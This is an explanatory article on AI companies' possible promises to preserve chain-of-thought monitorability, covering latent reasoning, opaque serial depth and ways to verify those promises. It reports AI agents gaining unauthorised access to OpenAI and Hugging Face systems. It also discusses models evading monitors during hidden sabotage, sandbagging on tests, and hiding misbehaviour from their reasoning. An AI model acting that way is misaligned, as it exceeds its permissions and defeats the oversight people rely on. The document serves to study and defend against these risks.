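These figures assume that the company has to choose between the two methods. If it could use both and the gains simply added up, it would get 18 units with A and 8 without, so giving up A would cost the full 10. If the methods partly overlapped and gave 12 units together, the cost would be 4. In general,

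cost of giving up A = best result with A allowed − best result without A.

To estimate this, a company has to study the alternatives as seriously as the method it might give up. It may have little reason to do that once method A is working.

One alternative to a looped model is a bigger ordinary model. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as though it had about 1.38 times as many parameters. On that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters would match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. A developer that gave up this kind of looping could build the larger model and get the same capability at a higher cost. Nobody has shown what the equivalent would be for designs that reason through thousands of latent steps.

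Researchers can also try to improve method B. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes looking for designs that put more of a model's thinking into readable text while staying competitive with latent reasoning. Training a small model to reason at great length probably wouldn't be enough, so it explores designs that vary how much computation a model uses. If work like this raised method B from 1 unit to 8, the loss from giving up A would fall from 9 units to 2, even if nobody learned anything new about A's dangers.

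### Comparing the candidates

Whether a direction is worth giving up depends on the safety loss and the gain over the next-best method. It also depends on how precisely a promise could define the direction, how easily other people could check that the promise was kept, and how hard the method would be to undo once a company had adopted it.

The safety loss is difficult to isolate, since nearly every improvement makes a model somewhat harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that a company estimate how much a new method improves what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and compare this with how much the method improves the model overall. The usual relationship between the two can be estimated from past models. A method that improves unwritten reasoning much more than that relationship predicts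 is a good candidate to give up. A method that fits the relationship may still be dangerous, but giving it up would be closer to giving up progress in general.

Developers should decide early about methods that would be hard to undo. Redwood Research points out that a company can drop a hard-to-monitor design more easily early in research and development. In a comment quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the researcher Alex Mallen warns that groups of agents might start communicating in internal numbers because it is more efficient, and that returning to models that think in ordinary language would then be a "huge cost".

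| Direction | Safety loss | Gain over the next-best method | How sharp is the line? | How easy is it to check? | How hard is it to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent reasoning | Small with two passes, large without a limit | Modest so far, but could grow | Sharp for unlimited designs; looped ones need a number | Fairly easy for someone who can see the design | Hard once later models build on it |
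| Grading the reasoning | Large if monitors rely on the text | Small so far | Sharp for direct grading, blurred for indirect effects | Needs training records, and companies have missed their own errors | Moderate, by retraining from an earlier version |
| Autonomous general agents | Large if people stop supervising them | Very large | Blurred, since autonomy comes in degrees | Outsiders can see products but not internal use | Hard once customers rely on them |
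| Automated AI research | Possibly the largest | Very large | Blurred, since AI already writes much of the code | Hard, because it happens inside the company | Very hard once people no longer understand the work |

These ratings are rough judgments, and the ones for agents and automated research are the least certain. Adding them up would be misleading, because one bad rating can make a promise useless. For example, automated AI research may be the most dangerous direction in the table, but a company could promise to avoid it, define it narrowly and change almost nothing. Developers can write the clearest promises about narrow techniques, but those techniques aren't necessarily the ones that matter most. Agents and automated research probably need rules about how people supervise them, rather than promises to avoid them.

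Latent reasoning does well in this comparison partly because developers have gained little from it so far, and that could change. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives six reasons to expect developers to switch to latent reasoning and seven to expect that they won't. The reasons against include the difficulty of training such models and the business value of being able to read a model's reasoning. If researchers solved the training problem, developers would lose much more by giving up latent reasoning than they would today.

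Developers therefore need a way to revise their choices as well as a list of methods to avoid. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes the most ambitious version, in which the United States and China would let each other see all of their AI research. If one side disliked something the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. The idea comes from *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Roughly, every AI researcher could run any experiment that any other researcher could. Decisions could then rest on good evidence about real methods, but developers would have to show their rivals nearly everything.

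Redwood's proposal is much less demanding. Each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could greatly increase latent reasoning, and what evidence would persuade it that a design was harmless. It would also explain how it trades performance against monitorability. Redwood would like companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and staff goes into the worrying designs, so that outsiders could debate a method before a company had built its next product around it.

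### The monitorability tax

The monitorability tax is the performance or money a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. In the invented example, it is 2 units when method B adds 8 and 9 units when method B adds 1. Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe a coordination problem in which everyone might benefit from monitorable models, but each developer fears losing to competitors that don't keep their models monitorable. They argue that the kind of coordination needed depends on how large the tax is compared with the benefit to society.

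Some of the benefit goes to the developer itself. Readable reasoning helps engineers find mistakes, for instance, and customers may value it. If this is worth 3 units to a company, the company will pay a tax of 2 without any outside pressure, but it won't willingly pay 9. Extending this reasoning gives roughly the following:

| Size of the tax | What might be enough |
|---|---|
| Lower than the developer's own benefit | A company norm |
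| Somewhat higher, but bearable if competitors also pay | An industry agreement |
| High enough to tempt companies to break a voluntary agreement | A law |
| High enough that developers abroad could take the lead by not paying | A treaty |
| Higher than the benefit to society | Nothing, because the promise isn't worth making |

An industry agreement could build on the voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which the White House and some of the leading AI companies released in October 2026. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions unanswered. Companies could put promises about particular methods in a similar document. If the tax made a law necessary, governments could ban unmonitorable models or take the milder step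 of refusing to buy them.

Nobody knows how much efficiency developers would eventually lose by giving up latent reasoning. In the SMELT comparison, looped models were at most about 1.2 times as efficient to train as ordinary ones. But when the three policy researchers informally asked people in technical AI safety how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time of artificial general intelligence, the median answer was ten times, though people disagreed enormously. One of the three guessed that coordination would probably fail if the gain was more than about threefold. The loss could therefore plausibly be small enough for a company to accept out of prudence, or so large that even a treaty might not hold.

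The tax could also rise after companies had made their promises, since latent reasoning will improve if anyone keeps working on it. Delaney and colleagues recommend some steps that would make sense however large the tax is. They recommend that companies publish the results of monitorability tests with each new model and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance. They also recommend that outside researchers look for ways to monitor and control the next generation of designs, in case efforts to preserve the present ones fail.

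### Promising a result

In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, proposes that developers promise a result rather than give up a named method. They would use a model internally only if it could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The monitor could use any interpretability tools the company uses in practice, so it wouldn't have to rely on the model's written reasoning. Hubinger would probably begin with something milder than a full ban, such as a joint statement by the companies or a transparency requirement.

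The tests would give a model an ordinary job and a harmful side task, while a monitor of similar ability watched for anything suspicious. Researchers would encourage the model to do its best to avoid detection, because they want to know what it could do, even if it wouldn't normally choose to do it. Hubinger thinks the trickiest part is probably deciding how much pressure to apply. With too little, researchers could miss an ability the model has, but training it directly against the monitor is probably too harsh a test in the long run. He would like the pressure to match what the model would realistically meet in its ordinary training.

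Hubinger worries about latent reasoning and graded chains of thought almost entirely because they could help a model hide sabotage. Defenders of these methods mostly argue that they won't. If the defenders are right, their models should pass the tests. A company whose model failed could either improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model harder to monitor.

A promise about results has the advantage of covering every cause of lost monitorability, including better pretraining, which a ban on latent reasoning would not address. Under Hubinger's proposal, a company whose ordinary models had become too good at hidden reasoning would have to stop using them until its monitors improved enough. One commenter liked the proposal for this reason but noted that it was "somewhat of a capability cap". In that respect it is closer to the threshold promises that Westover criticised than to selective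 abstention.

It also fits OpenAI's definition of monitorability, which is how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. People could do this by looking at the model's actions or internal numbers as well as its chain of thought. OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that its training is safe. A company like OpenAI should therefore already want the tests that Hubinger proposes.

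Another commenter doubted that companies' monitoring was good enough to support such a promise, because it had failed recently. Winter recounts that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's internal agents spent several days gaining unauthorised access to computer systems belonging to OpenAI itself and to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

### Ruling out a design

In the most detailed reply to Hubinger, a commenter thought his proposal was reasonable and better than no promise, but preferred a rule on architecture. Developers would promise not to train latent-reasoning models.

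The commenter's main objection is that tests of a finished model come too late. By then, the company's staff have put a great deal of work into the model and have strong incentives to use it. If it fails, they can argue that the researchers pushed it unfairly, that the test doesn't resemble real use, or that a little extra training has fixed the problem. Going back to the old design would mean repeating an extremely expensive training run, so the commenter expects companies to settle for half-measures and to have the same argument again with every new model.

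There is plenty of room for such arguments because, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game those tests. The tests also cover only a few kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know to look for. Someone reading a chain of thought may notice a problem that nobody thought to test for, so a model could pass every test and still be much harder to understand than the one before it.

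Hubinger answered that it would be easier to get a method removed from the next training run once there was clear evidence against it. The commenter agreed that evidence would help but thought it might come too late. Latent reasoning might make little difference to the first model that used it but make hidden reasoning improve faster in later ones.

As an invented example, suppose a company can choose between an ordinary design and a latent one, and its first model of either kind can, without writing anything, solve maths problems that take a student 10 minutes. This figure grows by half with each generation of the ordinary design and doubles with each generation of the latent one. After one generation, the figures are 15 and 20 minutes, and people could easily attribute the difference to better data. After four, they are about 51 and 160 minutes, so the difference is obvious, but by then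 the company has spent four generations building its software and expertise around the latent design.

The commenter has the stronger argument, at least for methods that companies have not yet adopted. A company can apply a rule on architecture before training begins, when it has the least to lose. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* claims the same advantage for one measure of how much a model can reason without readable text.

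Developers would also have to agree on what the rule forbids. One of Hubinger's commenters thought "neuralese" was too vague a term for anyone to enforce a rule against it consistently. Another said it could mean either a chain of thought that training has made impossible for people to interpret, or an architecture that lets a model reason for an unlimited number of steps without text. This commenter pointed out that the architecture has a precise mathematical definition, so a rule could ban it. They thought the architecture was less likely than the first kind to become a problem, with perhaps a 25% chance, but much more dangerous if it did.

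A ban on unlimited designs would cover Coconut, but looped models need a numerical limit, and one set too high would make the promise meaningless. The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger once proposed counting a model as relying mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in sequence without passing through something like words. Roger estimates that a forward pass of OpenAI's older model GPT-3 takes about 400 sequential operations. A model of that depth could therefore run 250 passes before writing anything and still meet the definition.

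*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* contrasts this with the view of Geoffrey Irving, who has been consulting experts on circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what circuits of limited size or depth can compute. So far, they agree that limiting depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. Irving thinks a model that can run hundreds of layers of computation between tokens would have only a "fake bound".

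A limit should apply to the most steps a model could take, whatever setting the company currently uses. With looped models, a company can change the number of passes after training. Geiping's team very rarely used 64 passes in training, yet the finished model could make good use of them. A company could train a model this way, promise to run it with two or three passes, and raise the number when a competitor got ahead. An ordinary model with the same maximum depth is no easier to monitor, but nobody can deepen it as easily after training.

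### How firm should the promise be?

The commenter who favoured a rule on architecture also asked whether developers could combine it with a promise about monitorability. If developers gave up the most extreme designs, fewer models would come close to failing monitorability tests, and companies would have less reason to dispute the results. The tests would also catch losses of monitorability that had other causes.

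In one version of this idea, companies would publish their monitorability results instead of promising to reach a pass mark, and an outside party would approve the methods. Companies would have less reason to game the tests, and they could include experimental tests that aren't reliable enough to decide whether to use a model. But a company could publish terrible results and use the model anyway, so this version depends heavily on public pressure.

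The industry's existing recommendations are much weaker. In its January 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that, "all else equal", developers prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long sequences of reasoning. It applies the same condition to its advice against training chains of thought to "look nice". In practice, all else is rarely equal. In the invented example, method A adds 10 units and method B adds 8, so a company could choose A without going against the recommendation.

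The Forum's suggestion that a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible comes closer to settling this case. It fits the choice between A and B well, although the Forum doesn't define "slightly". The Forum also warns that other considerations, such as the possible safety benefits of grading a model's reasoning, may override its recommendations.

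OpenAI's promise in the Astra system card has a similar gap. The company said it would accept no further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it had new ways to show that its models' alignment generalises, but it didn't name the limit. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls the promise vague and urges OpenAI to name the limit and state the promise more loudly.

At the other extreme, the Lawfare article by Cullen O'Keefe and Winter is subtitled "Advances in AI capabilities cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability." Taken literally, this would rule out method A even if method B offered very little, and it would rule out much ordinary pretraining as well. *Astra is hard to monitor* takes a position in between. Developers can't refuse every technique that reduces monitorability, so they have to decide how much benefit would justify a given reduction. But the law could still ban a single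 technique absolutely if it was so tempting that companies would otherwise race to use it.

### Scope, expiry and mistakes

Putting these pieces together, a company might promise something like this (the wording is invented):

> We will not train or use any general-purpose model above capability level X that can take more than N steps in a row without producing readable text. We will test all our other models above that level for their ability to evade monitors, and publish the results. This promise will last until independent reviewers find that tools for reading internal numbers catch as much misbehaviour as monitors that read text.

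Level X leaves room for small experiments, which researchers need to learn how dangerous latent reasoning is and whether anyone can interpret it. For its own reporting proposal, Redwood Research suggests covering every general-purpose model, including research prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. That moving threshold works well for reporting, but in a ban it would let the company build a latent-reasoning model as capable as today's best public model soon after six months had passed. A ban would need a fixed threshold or one that moves much more slowly.

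The expiry condition follows the Frontier Model Forum, which would prefer written reasoning only until interpretability provides similar insight. It also partly answers an objection from Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. He thinks that chains of thought were always too fragile for long-term safety, and that coordinating everyone around such a brittle technique is a terrible strategy. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that if something useful will eventually break, that's no reason to break it before there is a replacement. A promise with an end date or condition doesn't require chains of thought to stay readable forever. But they may stop being informative before the replacement is ready, and the promise has to allow for that, which is another reason to include the tests.

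Ending the promise could be dangerous too. If every company were allowed to start using latent reasoning on the same day, after years of building larger data centres, they might all devote that computing power to it at once and cause a sudden jump in capability. Raising N in stages, with new tests at each one, would reduce this risk.

A promise not to grade a model's reasoning needs to cover accidents, since both OpenAI and Anthropic have broken that rule unintentionally. If the promise is only "We will avoid it", staff know what to aim for but not what to do about errors. A company could also promise to inspect samples of what its graders see during every training run and, if they have seen the model's reasoning, to disclose that before using the model. How seriously the company takes the promise may matter as much as the wording. Redwood Research thinks Anthropic tries harder to correctly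 implement the more central parts of its safety plan, which suggests that its rule against grading the reasoning was not yet one of them.

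## How could outsiders check that a promise is kept?

Outsiders could check a promise about a model's architecture fairly easily if the company let a few of them ask about its designs. Before a model is trained, researchers can calculate its opaque serial depth, a measure of how much step-by-step reasoning the design allows without readable text. Promises about excluded data, training pressure and automated research are harder to check, in roughly that order. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't currently disclose enough for outsiders to check any of these promises.

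### Counting steps that nobody can read

A promise that a model will take no more than N steps without readable text needs a definition of a step. The obvious unit is a layer, which has no fixed meaning, so a company could describe every pair of layers as one layer and halve its count without changing the model.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind avoid this problem by borrowing a measure from the theory of computation. They break a model's calculation into a circuit of simple operations that take at most two numbers each. The circuit's depth is the number of operations in the longest chain where each needs the result of the one before, so operations that a machine could do side by side don't add to it. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions but only three steps, because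 a machine can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last two numbers. In general, adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Doubling a layer's width therefore adds only one step to each of its long sums, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

The next task is to mark the points where the model produces something readable. Each readable output *u* is a function *f*ᵤ of earlier readable text, and the opaque serial depth is

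max over *u* of [ min over circuits *C* that compute *f*ᵤ of (longest path through *C*) ].

In an ordinary transformer, every token is readable, so the count of opaque depth starts again with each one. A very long chain of thought therefore has the same opaque depth as a single forward pass. With Coconut, which feeds internal states back into the model, the count continues until the model writes a readable token. If a model can save internal numbers and load them in later conversations, its opaque depth has no fixed limit, because each saved item may build on earlier ones.

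The definition uses the shallowest circuit so that clumsy programming doesn't make a model look deeper than it is. It also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table listing the answer to every possible question would count as shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that does the same calculation gives an upper bound on the depth. That is enough to check a promise, because if the upper bound is below the promised limit, the true depth is too.

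Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models. The bounds range from 4,490 for the version with one billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Calculating a bound by hand for a new architecture can take several hours, so they also published a program that does it in seconds. Its bounds are about 28% higher because it misses some shortcuts. The program needs the code that defines the architecture but not a trained model.

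### What counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Researchers can translate Coconut's latent steps into likely words, and if those steps then counted as readable, Coconut would be no deeper than an ordinary model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let whoever uses the measure decide. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or looking at what training shaped that information to do.

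Redwood Research turned the second suggestion into a rule in September 2026 and published a fuller version in November. An output counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including prose, code and images. The developer must not have added other kinds of output, such as blends of several words or new symbols with no human meaning. The developer also must not have trained the model to use ordinary words as a code for something else.

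Without the condition about codes, a company could technically keep the promise by having a latent-reasoning model translate its internal numbers into a long passage of text after every step, then translate the passage back into numbers. Every step would pass through words, but a reader might learn nothing from them.

The definition of "readable" deliberately excludes the effects of ordinary reinforcement learning, even if they make the chain of thought hard to follow. A checker can therefore apply the definition before training begins, using only the architecture, the training plan and how the company intends to run the model. That makes it suitable for the rule on architecture that Hubinger's critic wanted.

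Redwood Research considered also requiring that models' written reasoning stay legible. But nobody can know in advance whether it will, and the requirement would give companies a reason to train their models to write clean English, which might make the text a less accurate record of how the models reason.

### A worked example

For a standard transformer, Redwood's measure is roughly

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ context length⌉ + 17).

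The width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model, and the context length is how many tokens the model can take into account. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Each layer does several long sums across its width and one across the context. The 17 covers smaller operations.

Suppose a model has 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context length of 131,072. Since 8,192 is 2¹³ and 131,072 is 2¹⁷, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, so the model has a depth of 60 × 86 = 5,160. Looping or latent reasoning multiplies this figure.

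| Design | Opaque serial depth | Compared with 17,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 5,160 | 0.3 times |
| Two loops through all layers | 10,320 | 0.6 times |
| Four loops through all layers | 20,640 | 1.2 times |
| 1,000 latent reasoning steps | 5,160,000 | about 300 times |

The comparison figure comes from Redwood Research. Among open models with a written chain of thought, it found none deeper than about 17,000, and it would be surprised if any closed model were more than twice as deep. A company could therefore promise to stay below 34,000 without giving up any ordinary model it is likely to have. The example model could still loop six times but couldn't take seven latent steps in a row. The measure clearly distinguishes Coconut-like designs from everything else, but not a modestly looped model from an ordinary one with more layers.

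Ordinary models would take a long time to reach such a limit. Among open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters active per token. If training computation keeps growing fivefold each year, and companies divide the increase evenly between larger models and more data, depth will grow by a factor of 5^(1/8), or about 22%, a year. At that rate, depth would take about seven years to quadruple, while looping a model's layers four times would quadruple it immediately. Matching the depth of 1,000 latent steps would take about 34 years.

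A promise would also have to include a method for counting operations, because different methods give very different numbers. Redwood's method gives the smallest Gemma model in the comparison a depth of 1,954, less than half the figure from Google DeepMind's method, partly because it counts more computation as a single operation. The difference can be much larger. Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of roughly 8,000, so Fabien Roger's limit of 100,000 operations would allow it only about 12 passes, compared with about 250 by Roger's own estimate.

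Redwood Research therefore recommends that companies report a model's depth as a multiple of the depth of a model whose architecture is public, counting both depths the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but outsiders can't easily use this comparison because they don't know how deep GPT-4 is.

### What the number leaves out

Opaque serial depth measures how much unwritten reasoning a design allows, so of two models with the same depth, one may be much harder to monitor than the other. Better pretraining lets a model do more within the same number of steps, and reinforcement learning can turn its chain of thought into gibberish, but neither changes the depth. Redwood Research also suspects that text diffusion models, which draft a whole passage and revise it repeatedly, would be harder to follow than models that write one token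 at a time. But diffusion models count as shallow if only text passes from one draft to the next.

The measure also misses some communication between agents. Suppose 1,000 agents already reason at length in internal numbers but send one another text. If they exchanged internal numbers instead, the longest chain of steps might hardly change, even though the group could now do 1,000 times as much connected computation without readable text. Redwood Research suggests also tracking the total computation a group of models can do before it has to communicate in text. Agents could also share parts of their stored intermediate results, which might let them pass on a lot of information while adding little to the longest chain.

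Sometimes the measure makes a model look more dangerous than it is. The Chinese open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs two repetitive rescaling procedures in each of its 61 layers. Each procedure adds about 100 steps, for a total of about 12,200 (61 × 2 × 100). But each rescales only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model learned in training, so planning couldn't happen there. Redwood Research calls this a flaw in its definition and would let companies argue for exceptions in such cases.

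Kimi-K3, another Chinese model, is a less clear case. Its depth comes from an unusual way of carrying information through the context. Redwood Research finds this somewhat concerning, though probably less concerning than the same depth from extra layers. Evaluators should decide on such exceptions before training, when the company has less to lose.

These problems make depth a poor substitute for testing models, but they matter less when checking a promise to avoid latent reasoning. Even an error of 100% makes little difference when the forbidden designs are hundreds of times deeper than the permitted ones.

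### Checking models that outsiders can't see

Anyone can calculate the depth of an open-weight model, but for a closed model, outsiders have to rely on what the company says about its architecture. Redwood Research has proposed a way for them to check those statements without the company publishing its designs.

For its most capable models, released or not, each company would report the rough distribution of depths, the greatest depth of any model in significant use, and the depth of the models its staff use most. An average could hide a single latent-reasoning model that did much of the company's most important research.

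Outside evaluators would verify the report, possibly without seeing the architecture. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if staff could also report false statements to the evaluators. An evaluator might ask several engineers separately whether anything except text passes from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next, or between agents.

Outsiders would have to ask quite specific questions. An engineer could truthfully call a model "looped four times" whether or not its loops share one set of intermediate results. A company could have the loops share these results to save memory, but then the first loop on a new token could use what the last loop had worked out for earlier tokens. The calculation could continue from one token to the next, and its depth would grow with the length of the text.

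Whistleblowing works better when many people know the truth. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a violation has a 3% chance of reporting it each year, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports it in the first year is about 22% if 50 people know (0.97⁵⁰) and 86% if only five do. Real employees don't act independently, and people who own shares in the company may be less willing to speak. Even the enormous Soviet biological weapons programme went on for 17 years after the treaty banning such weapons before a defector exposed it. An AI company's staff would take much smaller risks by talking, but a company planning to cheat could keep the project to a small team.

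Redwood Research also wants outside experts to review each company's evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months and whenever a new design greatly increases depth. The experts would see the full results, check that the company had described them accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with trade secrets removed. How well this worked would depend on who decided what to remove, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's evidence showed.

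Hubinger was unsure how hard researchers should push a model to evade its monitors. The Redwood proposal is to test several levels of pressure and report the range. Researchers would begin by asking the model to do a harmful side task without getting caught, then improve the prompt, then train the model to evade monitoring. They would need to do at least some training because the model might deliberately do badly on the test. They would also study real misbehaviour from ordinary use to find the largest planning steps the model took without writing them down.

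This would require companies to give up some secrecy, though perhaps not much. A depth of 10,320 could mean 120 ordinary layers or 60 layers looped twice, so a competitor would learn little from the number alone. Details of how agents communicate and the results of experiments would reveal more. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal sacrifices some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies this.

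### What three companies disclose now

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose. Jacob Davies and Oliver Guest wrote the first version for a July 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The updated audit covers disclosures up to mid-October.

The audit sets out five conditions for monitoring. A model has to need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, people have to be able to read it, and it has to reflect how the model reached its answer. A monitor has to catch harmful behaviour, and reading the chain of thought has to help it do so better than watching actions alone. The audit selected at least one disclosure for each condition from 21 possible disclosures.

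| Disclosure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to raw reasoning and architecture details | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How readable the reasoning is | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How well it reflects the model's actual reasoning | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How much harmful behaviour monitors miss | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| How much reading the reasoning helps monitors | Full | Full | Full |

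"Partial" typically means that a company tested only one area, published the result only in a research paper, or provided summaries instead of the raw reasoning. Even where all three companies received full marks, they used different tasks, conditions and measures, so readers can't easily compare their results.

The audit covers published information, and most of that comes from the companies' own tests. Outsiders can't repeat those tests without the raw chains of thought. Davies and Bearman recommend repeating the audit with evaluators who work inside the companies, or with an independent verification organisation that has deeper access.

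Some companies have already given outsiders more access. In a pilot assessment by METR in early 2026, participating developers shared internal models and those models' raw reasoning. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators raw reasoning when a particular safety question justifies it. Anthropic wrote in October that it would "generally seek" to share architecture details with outside evaluators when they were highly relevant to risk, though it warned about leaks. The access needed to check a promise about architecture therefore seems achievable, but Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's statements still allow them to refuse it.

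### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on companies that develop the most advanced models, and a code of practice from July 2025 describes how to meet them. Its safety chapter covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which at the time included every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains.

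Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report on it. The report gives a general description of the model's architecture, training method and data, and explains how they differ from those of the company's other models. It also outlines the techniques the company plans to use over the next six months. Companies must also take account of outside developments, including new architectures that make models more efficient or capable, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. A switch to latent reasoning ought to appear in these reports.

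After releasing a model, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including any chains of thought. Models that are at least as safe as a suitable reference model are exempt.

The code doesn't forbid latent reasoning or require companies to report opaque serial depth, and a general description may not be detailed enough to calculate it. The full reports go to a regulator, so the public can't use them to check a promise. They are also due just before release, after the company has paid for training. A model that a company keeps for its own research may not need a report, although the Redwood proposal treats such models as especially important. Still, misdescribing its architecture to the AI Office would be riskier for a company than being vague in a blog post.

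### Checking the other promises

Outsiders can't use opaque serial depth to check what data a company used, what its graders saw or who runs its research. In their audit, Davies and Bearman scored each possible disclosure from 1 to 5 for how well outsiders could verify it. Access to chains of thought got 5, architecture details got 3 and training pressure on the chain of thought got 1. The scores are rough because Davies and Bearman relied on their own judgment and defined only the ends of the scale. But they fit the general pattern that outsiders can learn more from a finished model about its design than about how a company trained it.

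From easiest to hardest, the promises might rank like this:

| Promise | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No latent reasoning | Architecture details, depth and staff interviews | Secret models and designs nobody asks about |
| 2. No hazardous biological data | Tests of the model and searches of the training data | A model may learn the same facts elsewhere |
| 3. No grading of the reasoning | Records of what graders received | Rare mistakes and incomplete records |
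| 4. No highly autonomous general agents | Products and records of internal use | Autonomy comes in degrees |
| 5. No automated AI research | Staff interviews and reviews of individual decisions | People may approve work without really deciding |

To check that a company excluded certain data from training, an evaluator could start by asking the model about the forbidden subject. A low score doesn't prove that the data was excluded, because the company might have included it and then trained the model to refuse or give wrong answers. The evaluator could then train a copy of the model on a small amount of the supposedly excluded material. O'Brien's filtered models resisted this kind of training, but a model that had learned the material and then been trained to conceal it would probably start answering correctly much sooner. A high score on the initial questions doesn't prove that the company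 cheated, since a capable model may infer some of the missing facts from permitted data.

Evaluators could also search the training data on the company's computers, so the data never left the building. To stop the company from showing them a cleaned copy, they could have it record a digital fingerprint of the data before training. They could then choose a few short stretches of the training run at random, repeat them with that data, and check whether the model changed in the same way. This would be expensive for a frontier model, and the random checks might still miss a small amount of forbidden data.

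Examining the finished model is much less helpful for checking a promise not to put **training pressure on the reasoning**. A harmless-looking chain of thought could come from a well-behaved model or from one that had learned not to mention its bad behaviour. Comparing the model's reasoning before and after reinforcement learning would show whether it had become less informative, but not why. Drori and colleagues found that grading only the answers can also make the reasoning less informative, so a company that kept its promise could appear to have broken it.

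Evaluators would need to see what the graders received. The company could let evaluators draw random samples from its training records, but they would also have to confirm that the records were complete, and a small sample would miss rare errors like Anthropic's smaller one. OpenAI's automatic scanner can cover far more records, and evaluators could test it by planting a few violations and checking whether it found them. Evaluators could also inspect the training software to make sure that graders couldn't receive the reasoning. That would prevent violations as well as detect them, but someone would have to repeat the inspection whenever the software changed.

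Outsiders can partly check a promise to limit autonomous agents by testing whether the agents a company sells ask for permission before acting. They can't see what the company's internal agents do without asking. Evaluators could check that from the company's activity records, provided the company had first defined which actions needed a person's approval.

**Automated AI research** is hardest to check because the promise depends on which decisions people actually make. Suppose a company promises that a person will approve every experiment, and one researcher approves 200 in an eight-hour day. The records would show perfect compliance, but the researcher would have spent an average of less than two and a half minutes on each. An evaluator could pick some of the approved experiments at random and ask the researcher to explain, without help from AI, why each was worth running and what could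 have gone wrong. Poor answers would suggest the AI system was making the decisions. But good answers about a few experiments wouldn't show who had chosen the overall direction of the research.

Monitoring data centres would help less here than with a general pause, because the same chips can run experiments designed by people or by AI. Even the company might not know which of the two designed its experiments. Its managers would see the approvals, but they might have little idea how often researchers simply accepted the AI system's suggestions.

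## What happened when OpenAI changed the architecture of Astra?

In September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, runs some of its layers in a loop. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calmed some critics by replying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Test results that OpenAI then released with the model showed that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than its predecessor. The loops may have contributed to this, but OpenAI hasn't released enough information for outsiders to say how much. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit", but hasn't said what the limit is.

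### The report and the reaction

The article appeared a day or two before Astra's release on September 3. Citing an unnamed person who knew about Astra's development, it described a looped design similar to the one Geiping and colleagues had built. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the article also mentioned OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible.

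Fortune quoted two critics of the change to Astra's design (Kahn, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that AI companies have very few red lines and that OpenAI seemed to have crossed one of them, if the report was true. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the change "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July.

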